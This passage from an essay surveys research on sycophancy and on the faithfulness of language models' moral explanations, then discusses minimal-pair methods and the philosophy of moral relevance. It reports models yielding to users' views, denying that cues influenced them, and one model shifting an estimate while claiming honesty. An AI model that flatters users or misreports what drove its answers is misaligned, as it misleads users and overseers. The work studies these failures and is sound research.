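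The remaining successes show that the trade-off can be avoided. On questions about obscure people and works, for example, the same Llama model gave in 42 percentage points less often after training and used notes to correct itself 10 points more often.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in much larger models. They added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions attributed to the user and 27% of those attributed to the trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

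Opus 5 is less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 by the usual measure, how often a model yields to the user. But that measure doesn't show that Opus 5 barely distinguished a textbook from an unsupported opinion, while Sonnet 5 treated them quite differently.

The researchers argue that yielding to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to information in the prompt, not mainly an attempt to please. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false belief had about the same influence as before. In two small models, they also set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the influence of users' false claims by 35% and that of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reductions were 42% and 25%. About a third of these weights were also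 among those that contributed most to accepting reliable sources.

### From factual questions to moral ones

It is uncertain whether this trade-off carries over to moral verdicts. Although new evidence on a factual question does not change which answer is correct, a new fact in a moral conversation often changes the correct verdict. When Sam mentions his flatmate's request, the model can call the act permissible without retracting its verdict on the original description. A model trained to defend its answers might therefore revise moral verdicts more readily than factual answers. But developers have no agreed answer key for moral cases, so they could easily train a model to keep its verdict when the user is right.

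Two results suggest that models' yielding to users on factual questions is partly separate from their yielding on moral ones. Shapira and colleagues tested their altered models on Reddit disputes in which the user pressed the model to change its mind after it had judged the narrator not at fault. Zeroing the weights reduced reversals only from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen, much less than it reduced factual sycophancy. Wang and Koch repeated their distance experiment on 17 factual questions with four models. Three showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen3.7-Max never adopted the suggested answers. Seventeen questions are too few to show that the distance effect is specific to morality, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about factual questions apply to moral ones, or the reverse.

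The DeepMind conversations, by contrast, are consistent with a general trade-off between resisting the user's view and responding to new facts. Claude was the model least influenced by the user's view and also the least responsive to new facts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most responsive to both. This could easily be a coincidence, since there were only four models and the new facts also contained arguments and hints.

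Reducing moral sycophancy is possible in some settings. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model, which made it more consistent but hardly less sycophantic. They also put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, and the rate at which it sided with the storyteller fell from 45.3% to 26.8%. They did not test whether it still changed its verdict when the storyteller added a relevant fact.

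That test would be simple to run on the letter case. After the model answers "wrong", the user says in one conversation that the flatmate had asked him to open the letter, and in another that he thinks opening it was fine. A successful intervention should reduce the effect of the user's opinion on the verdict without changing the effect of the flatmate's request.

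## Whether the stated reason is what changed the verdict

A model that changes its verdict usually gives a reason for the new one. Suppose Sam says in one message that his flatmate had asked him to open the letter and that he thinks opening it was fine. The model switches to "permissible" and gives the flatmate's consent as its reason. Consent is a good reason, but Sam's opinion may have caused the change.

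Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and merely plausible if it only sounds convincing. The best-known demonstration of the difference is from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that cues in a prompt could change models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. Recent models often ignore such cues, as *Value Leakage* notes, so newer studies look for influences that still change answers.

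### Finding the gap with paired prompts

Researchers can use minimal pairs to detect an unfaithful explanation if they also check whether the explanation cites the edited feature. In Sam's case, one version would leave out his opinion and another would leave out the request.

| | Explanation cites the feature | Explanation omits the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | The stated reason matches a cause | The stated reason leaves out a cause |
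| Verdict stays the same | The stated reason made no difference here | Nothing to explain |

A stated reason may be sincere even if it made no difference to the verdict. If Sam had permission and the letter was also urgent, either fact alone might be enough for a verdict of "permissible", so removing one would not change it.

The researcher also needs a version with no cue. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that without one, a model's usual preference for early options would count as part of the cue's effect.

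Explanations are most informative when the answer flipped. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that falls only when an edit flips the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If 5 answers in 100 flip and none of the explanations mentions the edit, the model still scores 95%, even though the mention rate among the flipped answers is zero.

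Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied this approach to hiring, loan and admissions decisions by seven models from 2025. They looked for features that shifted decisions significantly in one direction but were cited in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. One such feature in the loan task was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

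Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some unmentioned features may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Their method also counts a feature as mentioned when the model calls it irrelevant, so it can miss cases where a feature affected the decision but the model said it didn't.

### The direction-flipped influence audit

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, looked for such denials. They presented each choice with no cue, with a cue towards option A and with a matching cue towards option B. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

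The main task was to choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers also used DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts between values, and BBQ, a test of social stereotypes from which they removed the answer "unknown".

There were seven kinds of cue. In four, the user stated a preference, said a certain choice would make them happy, cited a survey, or repeated something they thought they had heard. The other three described what a thoughtful assistant would do, stated that the model belonged to one of the groups, or gave three examples of choices favouring that group.

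| Result | Saving lives | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after a cue, in points | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average difference between two runs without a cue, in points | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Balanced choices that responded unequally to the two cues | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The shifts were 5 to 14 times the noise floor. To check whether the models were responding to the content of the cues, the researchers replaced some of them with similar sentences about irrelevant matters, such as which group listens to more jazz. The real cues had more than twice the effect of these replacements in every version tested except Llama without reasoning.

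The matching cue is useful because a model can look balanced without a cue and still be easier to push in one direction. It also reveals backfires, where a cue moves the model away from the option the cue supports. Without reasoning or a cue, GPT-5.2 saved the old over the young in 42% of runs. This fell to 11% when the user preferred the young, but it also fell to 26% when the user preferred the old.

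Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A user who supplies three examples may be showing the model which rule to follow, and a survey is some evidence, though weak, of what people think. The audit measures how far context moves a choice, so someone still has to judge whether the shift is justified.

### Asking the model about the cue

Blandfort and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and whether it had done so. Another model sorted the replies.

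| Model and task | Direction of the effect | Runs | Admitted an effect | Named the cue but denied an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | Against the cue | 2,700 | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | Against the cue | 2,400 | 24.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2, saving lives | With the cue | 900 | 31.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2, BBQ | With the cue | 900 | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek, saving lives | Against the cue | 100 | 92.0% | 2.0% |
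| DeepSeek, saving lives | With the cue | 5,800 | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek, BBQ | With the cue | 4,500 | 50.1% | 47.0% |

Across significant backfires, the models named the cue and denied its effect in 78% of runs. That figure almost entirely reflects GPT-5.2, which produced 5,100 of the 5,200 runs. DeepSeek mostly admitted the effect, but it had only 100 backfire runs, the number the researchers sampled for a single combination of groups, cue and direction.

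The 78% includes every run in a condition where the cue had a significant effect overall, so it is also not a rate of false denials. When the user preferred the old, GPT-5.2's rate of saving them fell by 16 points, so the cue may have changed as few as 16 choices in 100. In that case, the model could truthfully have said of the other 84 that it would have chosen the same way without the cue. In one run, GPT-5.2 may well have been telling the truth when it denied that a remark about saving the elderly had affected it and said it had chosen the larger group, three people instead of two.

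On BBQ, GPT-5.2's responses acknowledged the cue's effect in 79% of runs when the cue had worked as intended, but in only 25% when it had the opposite effect. This difference is harder to dismiss, though differences in the size of the shifts could account for part of it.

### Estimating how many denials are false

*Value Leakage* describes a way to estimate the minimum number of false denials. In one experiment, the user asked for an accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should send money to the good cause half the time.

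The researchers estimated the share of biased runs as follows, where *p* is the share on the good side with the bet and *p*₀ the share without it:

Biased share = (*p* − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀)

If 90 runs in 100 land on the good side, the biased share is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, or 80 runs. To avoid overcounting false denials, the researchers attributed the bias first to the runs whose reasoning admitted it, then to those that mentioned a possible bias, then to those that were silent. If only 20 of the 90 runs fell into those three groups, at least 60 of the denials must have been false.

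The models' moral preferences biased their factual estimates. The biased share was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6. Qwen3.6 and Gemini often admitted aiming for the good cause, while the Claude models denied a large share of their bias. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly stating that it was being honest.

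In GPT-5.2's backfire, the share of choices saving the young rose from 58% to 74%. By the same formula, the cue would have determined roughly 38% of the choices, including some that would have been the same without it. GPT-5.2 reported an effect in only 16.5% of its backfire runs on this task. If that average holds here, at least a fifth of the runs contained a false denial, which is far fewer than 78%.

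### How reasoning changes the influence of cues

In the influence audit, reasoning made some cues weaker and others much stronger. The percentages below show how much each cue's effect, measured in log-odds, changed when the researchers turned reasoning on.

| Cue | Saving lives | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| User's preference, emotional appeal or role-play | −65% on average | −5% to −26% |
| Survey, hearsay or appeal to virtue | Weaker | Stronger |
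| Three examples | +223% | +251% |

The written reasoning may explain this, since models often rejected social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason right-handed lives might be worth more. Backfires in the life-saving task often came with reasoning about fairness. For example, one model chose to save nine Nigerians rather than ten Americans to avoid national bias.

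The model's written reasoning was only a rough guide to a cue's effect. Cues had larger effects when the model wrote that it would follow them, and the median effect was zero when it wrote that it rejected them. But some cues that the reasoning never mentioned had strong effects.

### Reasoning that matters but leaves out the cause

In *MoReBench* (2025), researchers replaced models' own reasoning on 30 moral dilemmas with arguments that experts had written for both options. The substituted text could change the final choice, and the paper calls written reasoning "moderately faithful" in moral cases. The experiment shows that written reasoning influences the verdict, but not that it states everything that influenced the verdict.

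*Thought Branches* (2025) traced how a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The researchers took reasoning from a run with a hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to the same exam question without the hint. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely with each sentence. Hints also made models write "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. In the letter case, Sam's opinion could lead a model to dwell on his flatmate's request and pass quickly over her privacy. Consent would then help cause the verdict, but the explanation would omit why the model gave it so much attention.

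An omission may also result from limited space. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that sampling more drafts made it much more likely that at least one would mention a professor's suggested answer. Extra drafts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so limited space doesn't explain every omission.

The explanations a model gives after its reasoning can leave out still more. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They planted a sentence in the model's reasoning telling it to leave out Einstein, either because it hated humans or because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Across 50 such lists, planting these sentences reduced how often the expected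 item appeared from more than 99% of the time to between 7% and 44%. When asked about the omission, the models gave the planted reason in 1 to 18% of cases if it was hateful and in 14 to 71% if it was milder.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a similar difference between reasoning and visible answers. Twelve open models followed misleading hints on factual questions in 10,506 cases. More than half of the visible answers didn't acknowledge the hint, but in only 11.8% of cases did neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledge it. These rates depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic methods gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

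The order of reasoning and verdict matters in moral cases too. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, models that decided first saved the larger group less often than models that reasoned first (0.64 against 0.79, where 1 means always). Yet the models that decided first appealed more to outcomes in their explanations. This would be odd if the explanations described how the models decided, although "outcomes" included a person's future contribution as well as the number of lives. Reasons given before the decision also corresponded more closely to the models' choices than reasons given afterward.

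### Predicting the next verdict

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models predicted each one's answer to a related question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

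Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore contained some information about how the models decided.

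The models' explanations helped least with moral choices. The average gain was 6% on Moral Machine dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although the numbers were still equal. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

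Each model answered each question only once, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and concluded that randomness did not explain most of the unfaithfulness.

Training may improve such reports. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o reported how heavily it weighed different attributes in choices such as which cereal a fictional character would prefer. The correlation between its reports and the weights estimated from its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 after training.

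### Whether a later explanation can still justify the verdict

One could reply that the stated reason only has to justify the verdict, not explain how the model reached it. A judge may decide on a hunch and then write an opinion that other lawyers can check. Similarly, if a model calls Sam's act permissible because his flatmate asked him to open the letter, the argument is sound even if Sam's own view of the act prompted the verdict. Sam can check the argument because he knows whether she asked him and can see why it matters.

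This reply is convincing when the stated reason settles the case. It is weaker when the verdict depends on how several considerations are weighed, because a model can then write a reasonable argument for either side. Claude's two explanations of the same debt ratio might each persuade a reader who saw only that one, but together they show that the ratio did not determine the decision.

The reply also doesn't cover a model's statements about itself, such as "Your opinion didn't influence me." Only comparisons between versions of the case can test that statement, whereas the argument from consent supports "It was permissible because she asked you to," which is a claim about the act.

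Sam can therefore judge the verdict by examining the facts and the argument, but a researcher needs many versions of the case to judge the process that produced it, since a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason or the wrong answer from false information. If Sam only wants to know whether he owes his flatmate an apology, the verdict and a sound argument may be enough. A housing office that uses the model to settle hundreds of disputes also needs a reliable process, because nobody will check every argument.

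Readers easily confuse the stated reason with what changed the verdict. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in moral reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had detected errors in the reasoning. They were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts, and an explanation that doesn't mention what changed the verdict has an omission.

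## When a feature's relevance depends on the rest of the case

A minimal pair shows a feature's effect with the rest of the case held fixed. In the letter case, the flatmate's request to open her post should move the verdict to "permissible". If the letter were addressed to a neighbour, the same request should change nothing, because the flatmate has no right to let Sam read it. Even the weekday can matter, since if the flatmate had told Sam to open anything that came after Wednesday, changing Tuesday to Thursday would make it permissible to open her letter. Philosophers have argued for half a century about how far a result from one pair of cases applies to others.

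### The drowning cousin

The best-known pair of cases comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). The American Medical Association allowed doctors to stop treating a dying patient in some circumstances but forbade them to kill one. People often defend this policy by saying that killing is worse than letting die. Rachels tested whether it is worse in itself by describing two cases that he meant to be alike in every other respect.

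Smith and Jones each stand to inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the child in the bath. Jones sneaks in with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under, and the child drowns without his help.

Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could defend himself by saying that he only stood and watched, and Rachels called that defence "a grotesque perversion of moral reasoning". He concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, in a hospital or anywhere else. He suggested that people think killing is worse in itself because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve doctors with humane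 motives, and they mistake this difference in motive for a difference between the acts.

Some critics doubt that the two cases match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill offers a pair of cases in which Jones has both options. Jones is about to gas his cousin when he notices a gas leak that will kill the child anyway. In one version he lets the leak kill him. In the other he repairs the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill judges the second version worse. One could reply that the repair reveals a stronger wish to kill, so the motive has changed too. Hill answers that a wish to kill is worse than a wish to let die only because killing is worse. But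 someone who repairs a leak to commit a murder seems more dangerous whether or not killing is worse than letting die.

Another worry is that the wickedness of both men hides a real difference between killing and letting die. Richard Trammell, whom *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* quotes, compares this to trying to tell two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice. A language model would probably answer "wrong" on every run for both Smith and Jones, so only severity ratings could show whether it treats killing as worse.

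### Kagan's objection

In *The additive fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan objected that even if the cases match and Jones really is as bad as Smith, this wouldn't show that the difference between killing and letting die never matters, because a feature may matter in one setting and not in another.

Rachels's inference works only if a feature that matters makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan traced this idea to the assumption that an act's moral status is a sum, to which each feature contributes separately. If so, changing one feature in a given way always changes the total by the same amount. But he asked why the features should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function. When two numbers are multiplied, the effect of doubling one depends on the other, and if the other is zero, doubling has no effect.

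Other pairs give the opposite result. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes a case in which you are driving two injured people to hospital when you see a boulder rolling towards a third person, Charlie, who is trapped. If you stop to save him, the other two will die. In the matching case, the boulder blocks the road, and you can get past only by pushing it onto Charlie. In both cases, either Charlie or your two passengers will die, but it seems permissible to drive on and impermissible to push the boulder. This pair suggests that killing is worse than letting die, while the bathroom pair suggests that it is not, so a single pair cannot settle the question.

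A single pair of cases can show that a feature sometimes matters, if it reveals a moral difference, or that the feature sometimes doesn't matter, if it reveals none. No single pair can establish the claim Rachels was defending, that killing is never worse in itself than letting die.

Warren Quinn's view explains why the two pairs differ. He holds that harming someone is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. This doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified failure to save. Saving two lives may justify leaving Charlie to die but not killing him, while nothing justifies what either Smith or Jones did. Quinn compares this to privacy, where a police entry into your home is easier to justify than a stranger's, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad. A researcher who tests a feature only on unjustified acts can therefore miss its effect on how hard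 an act is to justify.

*The Structure of Normative Ethics* (Kagan, 1992) treats listing the morally relevant factors and working out how they interact as separate tasks. In Kagan's example, someone has to steal a boat to save a drowning person. Knowing that the rescue counts in favour of the act and the theft counts against it doesn't settle whether to take the boat. Similarly, a researcher who has listed consent, intent and stakes still has to work out how each one matters when the others are present.

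Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that addition is not really the problem. He discusses a view of Kant's, on which happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. This seems to rule out adding the value of happiness to the value of virtue. But the simple rule for adding, *v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*), is absurd anyway. If *Y* is the same proposition as *X*, it implies that *v*(*X*) = 2*v*(*X*), so everything has a value of zero. The rule counts twice whatever the two propositions share. Brown's corrected rule avoids this:

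*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*)

It is compatible with Kant's view because the last term lets the effect of happiness depend on whether the person is virtuous. The total is still a sum of values, but happiness no longer contributes a fixed value to it. Rachels's inference depends on that fixed contribution, so it still fails after Brown's correction.

### Reasons that change sides

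Jonathan Dancy argues that variation of this kind is normal. According to his view, holism about reasons, a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason at all in another, or may be a reason against it. The table gives some of his examples, several from his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, and the others from *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout that discusses his work.

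| Fact | What it usually supports | Exception | What it supports there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something looks red | Believing that it is red | You have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue | Believing that it is blue |
| An act is illegal | Not doing it | You want to protest against the law | Doing it |
| You borrowed a book from someone | Returning it to them | They had stolen it from a library | Nothing |
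| You promised to do something | Doing it | You promised under duress | Nothing |
| An act would give you pleasure | Doing it | The act is squashing worms for fun | Not doing it |
| An act is considerate | Doing it | The act is wiping a torturer's brow | Nothing |

Dancy means that the usual reason is absent in these cases, rather than present but outweighed. Once you have taken the drug, the fact that something looks red is no evidence that it is red.

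He also distinguishes reasons from the conditions that affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. An appreciative audience enables the remark's humour to be a reason to make it, and an unduly sombre mood strengthens that reason. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it.

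Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on general principles. On this view, a good judge uses past cases to learn how a feature can matter, then looks at the new case to see how it matters there. A researcher testing with minimal pairs would therefore have to predict the direction of a verdict change separately for each case. In the sensitivity condition, *d* could be −1 for a promise freely given and 0 for one extracted by threats. When *d* is 0, a change in the verdict is a failure of invariance, even though promises are on the list of relevant features.

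### A fuller description

Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, reply that Dancy's table describes its facts incompletely. The reason to return a book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner, and the reason to keep a promise is that you made it freely. Described this way, each fact always counts in the same direction. Consent can be treated similarly. The effect of "she said yes" varies, but the effect of "the person whose letter it is agreed freely, knowing what she was agreeing to" is much more stable.

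Dancy has two main answers. First, the description may keep growing. A promise must not be made under duress or be a promise to do something immoral, and the exceptions have no obvious end. Second, the longer description mixes a reason with the conditions under which it counts. The absence of a threat is not itself a reason to keep a promise. Likewise, that Sam did not threaten his flatmate is not a reason to open her post, although it affects whether her agreement gives him permission.

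*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* responds that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases. That seems right for consent, where a few conditions cover most of the exceptions people raise. But the response doesn't refute Dancy's more cautious claim that the list need not end, even if it sometimes does.

Some generalists reject the examples instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers a bluffing game whose rules allow lying. A holist can hold that lying doesn't make a move worse in this game, and may even make it better by making the game more exciting. A generalist can hold that the lie still counts against the move but that the players' harmless pleasure outweighs it. Both would call the bluff permissible, so we could not tell from a model's verdict on the game which view the model fits.

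Holism is also compatible with rules, because a rule can specify when a feature counts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Kant arguably had such a rule, on which happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such rules would be "cosmic accidents", but critics answer that this depends on what moral properties are.

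A researcher can leave that dispute open, because both sides accept that a simple description such as "he promised" does not have the same effect in every case. Their disagreement matters more for predicting new cases. If a manageable rule exists, a model that has learned it should handle untested combinations of features; otherwise, success on one set of cases is weaker evidence about the next. Dancy's idea of a default is a practical compromise. Pain, for instance, is bad unless something explains why it is not. Before running a test, a researcher can predict that a feature will have its usual effect and require a reason for each exception.

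### Four versions of the letter

The simplest way to check whether one feature changes the effect of another is to vary both. In the invented figures below, Sam opens the letter with or without his flatmate's permission, and either out of curiosity or to help her. The percentages show how often a model answers "wrong".

| | Curious | Helpful | Effect of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | 90% | 40% | −50 points |
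| Consent | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Effect of consent | −80 points | −35 points | |

Each row and each column is a minimal pair. Testing intent only in cases without consent would show a large effect (50 points), while testing it only in cases with consent would show almost none (5 points). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 45 points. Comparing the two effects of consent gives the same result (80 − 35).

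If *c* is 1 when Sam has permission and *h* is 1 when he means to help, and each is otherwise 0, the table becomes:

P("wrong") = 0.90 − 0.80*c* − 0.50*h* + 0.45*ch*

Without the last term, the probability of "wrong" for a helpful Sam with permission would be −0.40, which is impossible. The two effects are too large to be independent on this scale.

The average effect of intent is 27.5 points, which is not the effect in either row. A model whose probability of "wrong" fell by 27.5 points in both rows would have the same average, even though Sam's motive would affect it equally with or without permission. The average also depends on the mix of cases, so two careful studies could report different averages for a model that behaved identically in both. For this model, the average would be 41 points if 80% of the cases lacked consent and 14 points if only 20% did.

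Part of this interaction comes from the percentage scale, because the probability of "wrong" starts at only 10% with consent. Helpful intent lowers the log-odds of "wrong" by 2.6 without consent and by about 0.75 with it. If it had lowered them by 2.6 with consent too, the probability would have fallen from 10% to about 1%, a drop of nine points instead of five. Most of the gap between 50 and 5 points is therefore due to the low starting probability. The rest is due to intent having less effect on the log-odds once Sam had permission.

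Interactions also take more data to measure. When all the probabilities are near 50%, an interaction has about 1.4 times the standard error of a single paired shift with the same number of runs per version. Matching the single shift's precision takes twice as many versions and twice as many runs of each, or four times as many runs in total. If every combination of features is tested, each added feature doubles the number of versions. The seven features in the first table about Sam's letter would take 128 versions, or 12,800 runs at 100 runs each. It is more practical to test only combinations in which one feature could plausibly alter another's relevance, such as consent and intent, or consent and the name on the envelope. Fränken and colleagues' stories about means and side effects, with eight versions of each scenario, already have a suitable design.

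### When a model should not respond

If Sam's flatmate has asked him to open her letter, his curiosity does not make opening it wrong, so the model is right to answer "permissible" almost every time, whatever his motive. With 100 runs of each version, the five-point effect of intent in the consent row is only 1.3 standard errors. A researcher who applied the sensitivity condition to that row alone would wrongly count this as a failure to respond to intent.

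Requiring the verdict to change with Sam's motive even when he has permission would favour a worse model. Suppose that, when Sam has permission, another model answers "wrong" in 60% of runs if he is curious and in 10% if he wants to help. Motive has a clear effect in the expected direction, but when Sam is curious the model usually condemns him for doing what his flatmate asked.

The row without consent helps to distinguish a model that correctly doesn't respond to Sam's motive from one that fails to detect it. The verdict of the model in the table moved by 50 points in that row, so the model can detect the motive and use it. There would be no such evidence for a model whose verdict moved in neither row. The researcher can also ask about Sam's character, because his curiosity may reflect on it even when the act is permissible. A model might reasonably give the same verdict on the act in both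 versions but rate Sam's character lower when he acts out of curiosity.

The researcher should therefore predict a large fall in "wrong" in the row without consent, and little or no fall in the row with it. A model that passes all four versions might still fail in other settings, for example by accepting the flatmate's permission to open a neighbour's letter.

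## Disagreement about which features are relevant

A researcher who treats consent as relevant and the weekday as irrelevant in the letter case has already taken a moral position. If a model's verdicts reflect a different position, the test counts this as an error, although the researcher may be the one who is mistaken. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar define morally relevant features in *Beyond Verdicts* as those that "reasonably ought to have some bearing" on the right course of action. Applying a definition that contains "ought" requires a moral judgment, so the test is circular to some degree.

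In a 2026 *Nature* paper on evaluating moral competence, Julia Haas and colleagues also use the distinction between relevant and irrelevant features to define what they want to measure. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). They recommend test questions in which researchers can swap relevant and irrelevant features in and out. For example, lying to a spouse may be fine if it protects a surprise party, but it is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Few readers will object to either example, but many of the features that researchers edit are harder to classify.

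### How much damage the circularity does

People who disagree about a verdict often agree about which features are relevant to it. One reader may think Sam wronged his flatmate by opening her junk mail, and another may think he did nothing wrong, but neither will think it matters that he did it on a Tuesday. A researcher can therefore test whether the weekday changes a model's verdict without knowing which reader is right.

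A researcher can also state a result conditionally. Suppose a model becomes more willing to break a rule when the person in danger is the user's sister. The size of that shift can be measured without deciding whether family ties should matter. The researcher can then report that the shift is a bias if family ties are morally irrelevant, and sensitivity to a relevant feature if they are not.

The circularity is more serious when the model under test helps to draw up the list. Kilov and colleagues do not let one model grade another's moral sensitivity in MORPH-1K, because the grader would need the ability being tested. But GPT-5.4 wrote the irrelevant details for their cases and was also one of the eight models they tested. They accepted an edited case only if a scoring program found a lower ratio of moral to non-moral words than in the original. This check can miss morally relevant details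 that are described without moral words, such as "Sam had not slept for two nights", which might partly excuse him.

GPT-5.4 then added features that would matter morally in other circumstances but not in the case at hand. Two experts reviewed a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. If one addition in ten had been relevant, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 4% chance of containing none. A high error rate is therefore unlikely. The sample can't rule out a rate of a few percent, but that would have little effect on an average over 1,000 cases.

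Another risk is inferring that a feature is morally relevant because it changes people's judgments. Sauter and Schirmer call stated consequences, vivid emotion and family ties "morally relevant" and chose them because psychologists had found that they alter human judgment. But the order of the options also alters human judgment, and Sauter and Schirmer treat it as noise and average over it. Influence on people therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of feature, and the researchers rely on their own view of what should matter.

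### Emotion

Three studies from 2026 edit the emotional content of a case. Sauter and Schirmer treat this content as relevant, but Shaw and colleagues treat it as irrelevant, as does *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026).

| Study | Example of an edit | Whose emotion it is | What it could bear on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauter and Schirmer | A recording of hostages screaming | The victims' | The harm that the act would prevent |
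| Saim and Jiang | "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" | The agent's, during the act | Motive and character |
| Shaw and colleagues | A drunk man grabs your sleeve earlier that day | The agent's or the judge's, about something else | At most, an excuse |

The hostages' screams are part of the case and describe suffering that killing the gang's leader would end. The drunk man, by contrast, has nothing to do with the later choice. In some tests, Shaw and colleagues put the word "Later" between the story and the dilemma to stress that they were separate. Someone can consistently hold that a victim's distress matters and that an unrelated bad mood does not. But Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual", and that they could not validate it for every purpose.

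It is less clear that vividness itself should matter. The recording may add no suffering that readers could not already infer from the kidnapping. It may still help a reader who would otherwise pass over the word "hostages" without imagining captivity, and so underestimate what is at stake. But a silent hostage is in as much danger as one who screams, and a judge who responds to screams will favour victims whose suffering is described more vividly. A researcher could check for this by describing the gang leader's fear of death just as vividly. If the verdict then returned to the original one, the model would have been responding to one-sided description.

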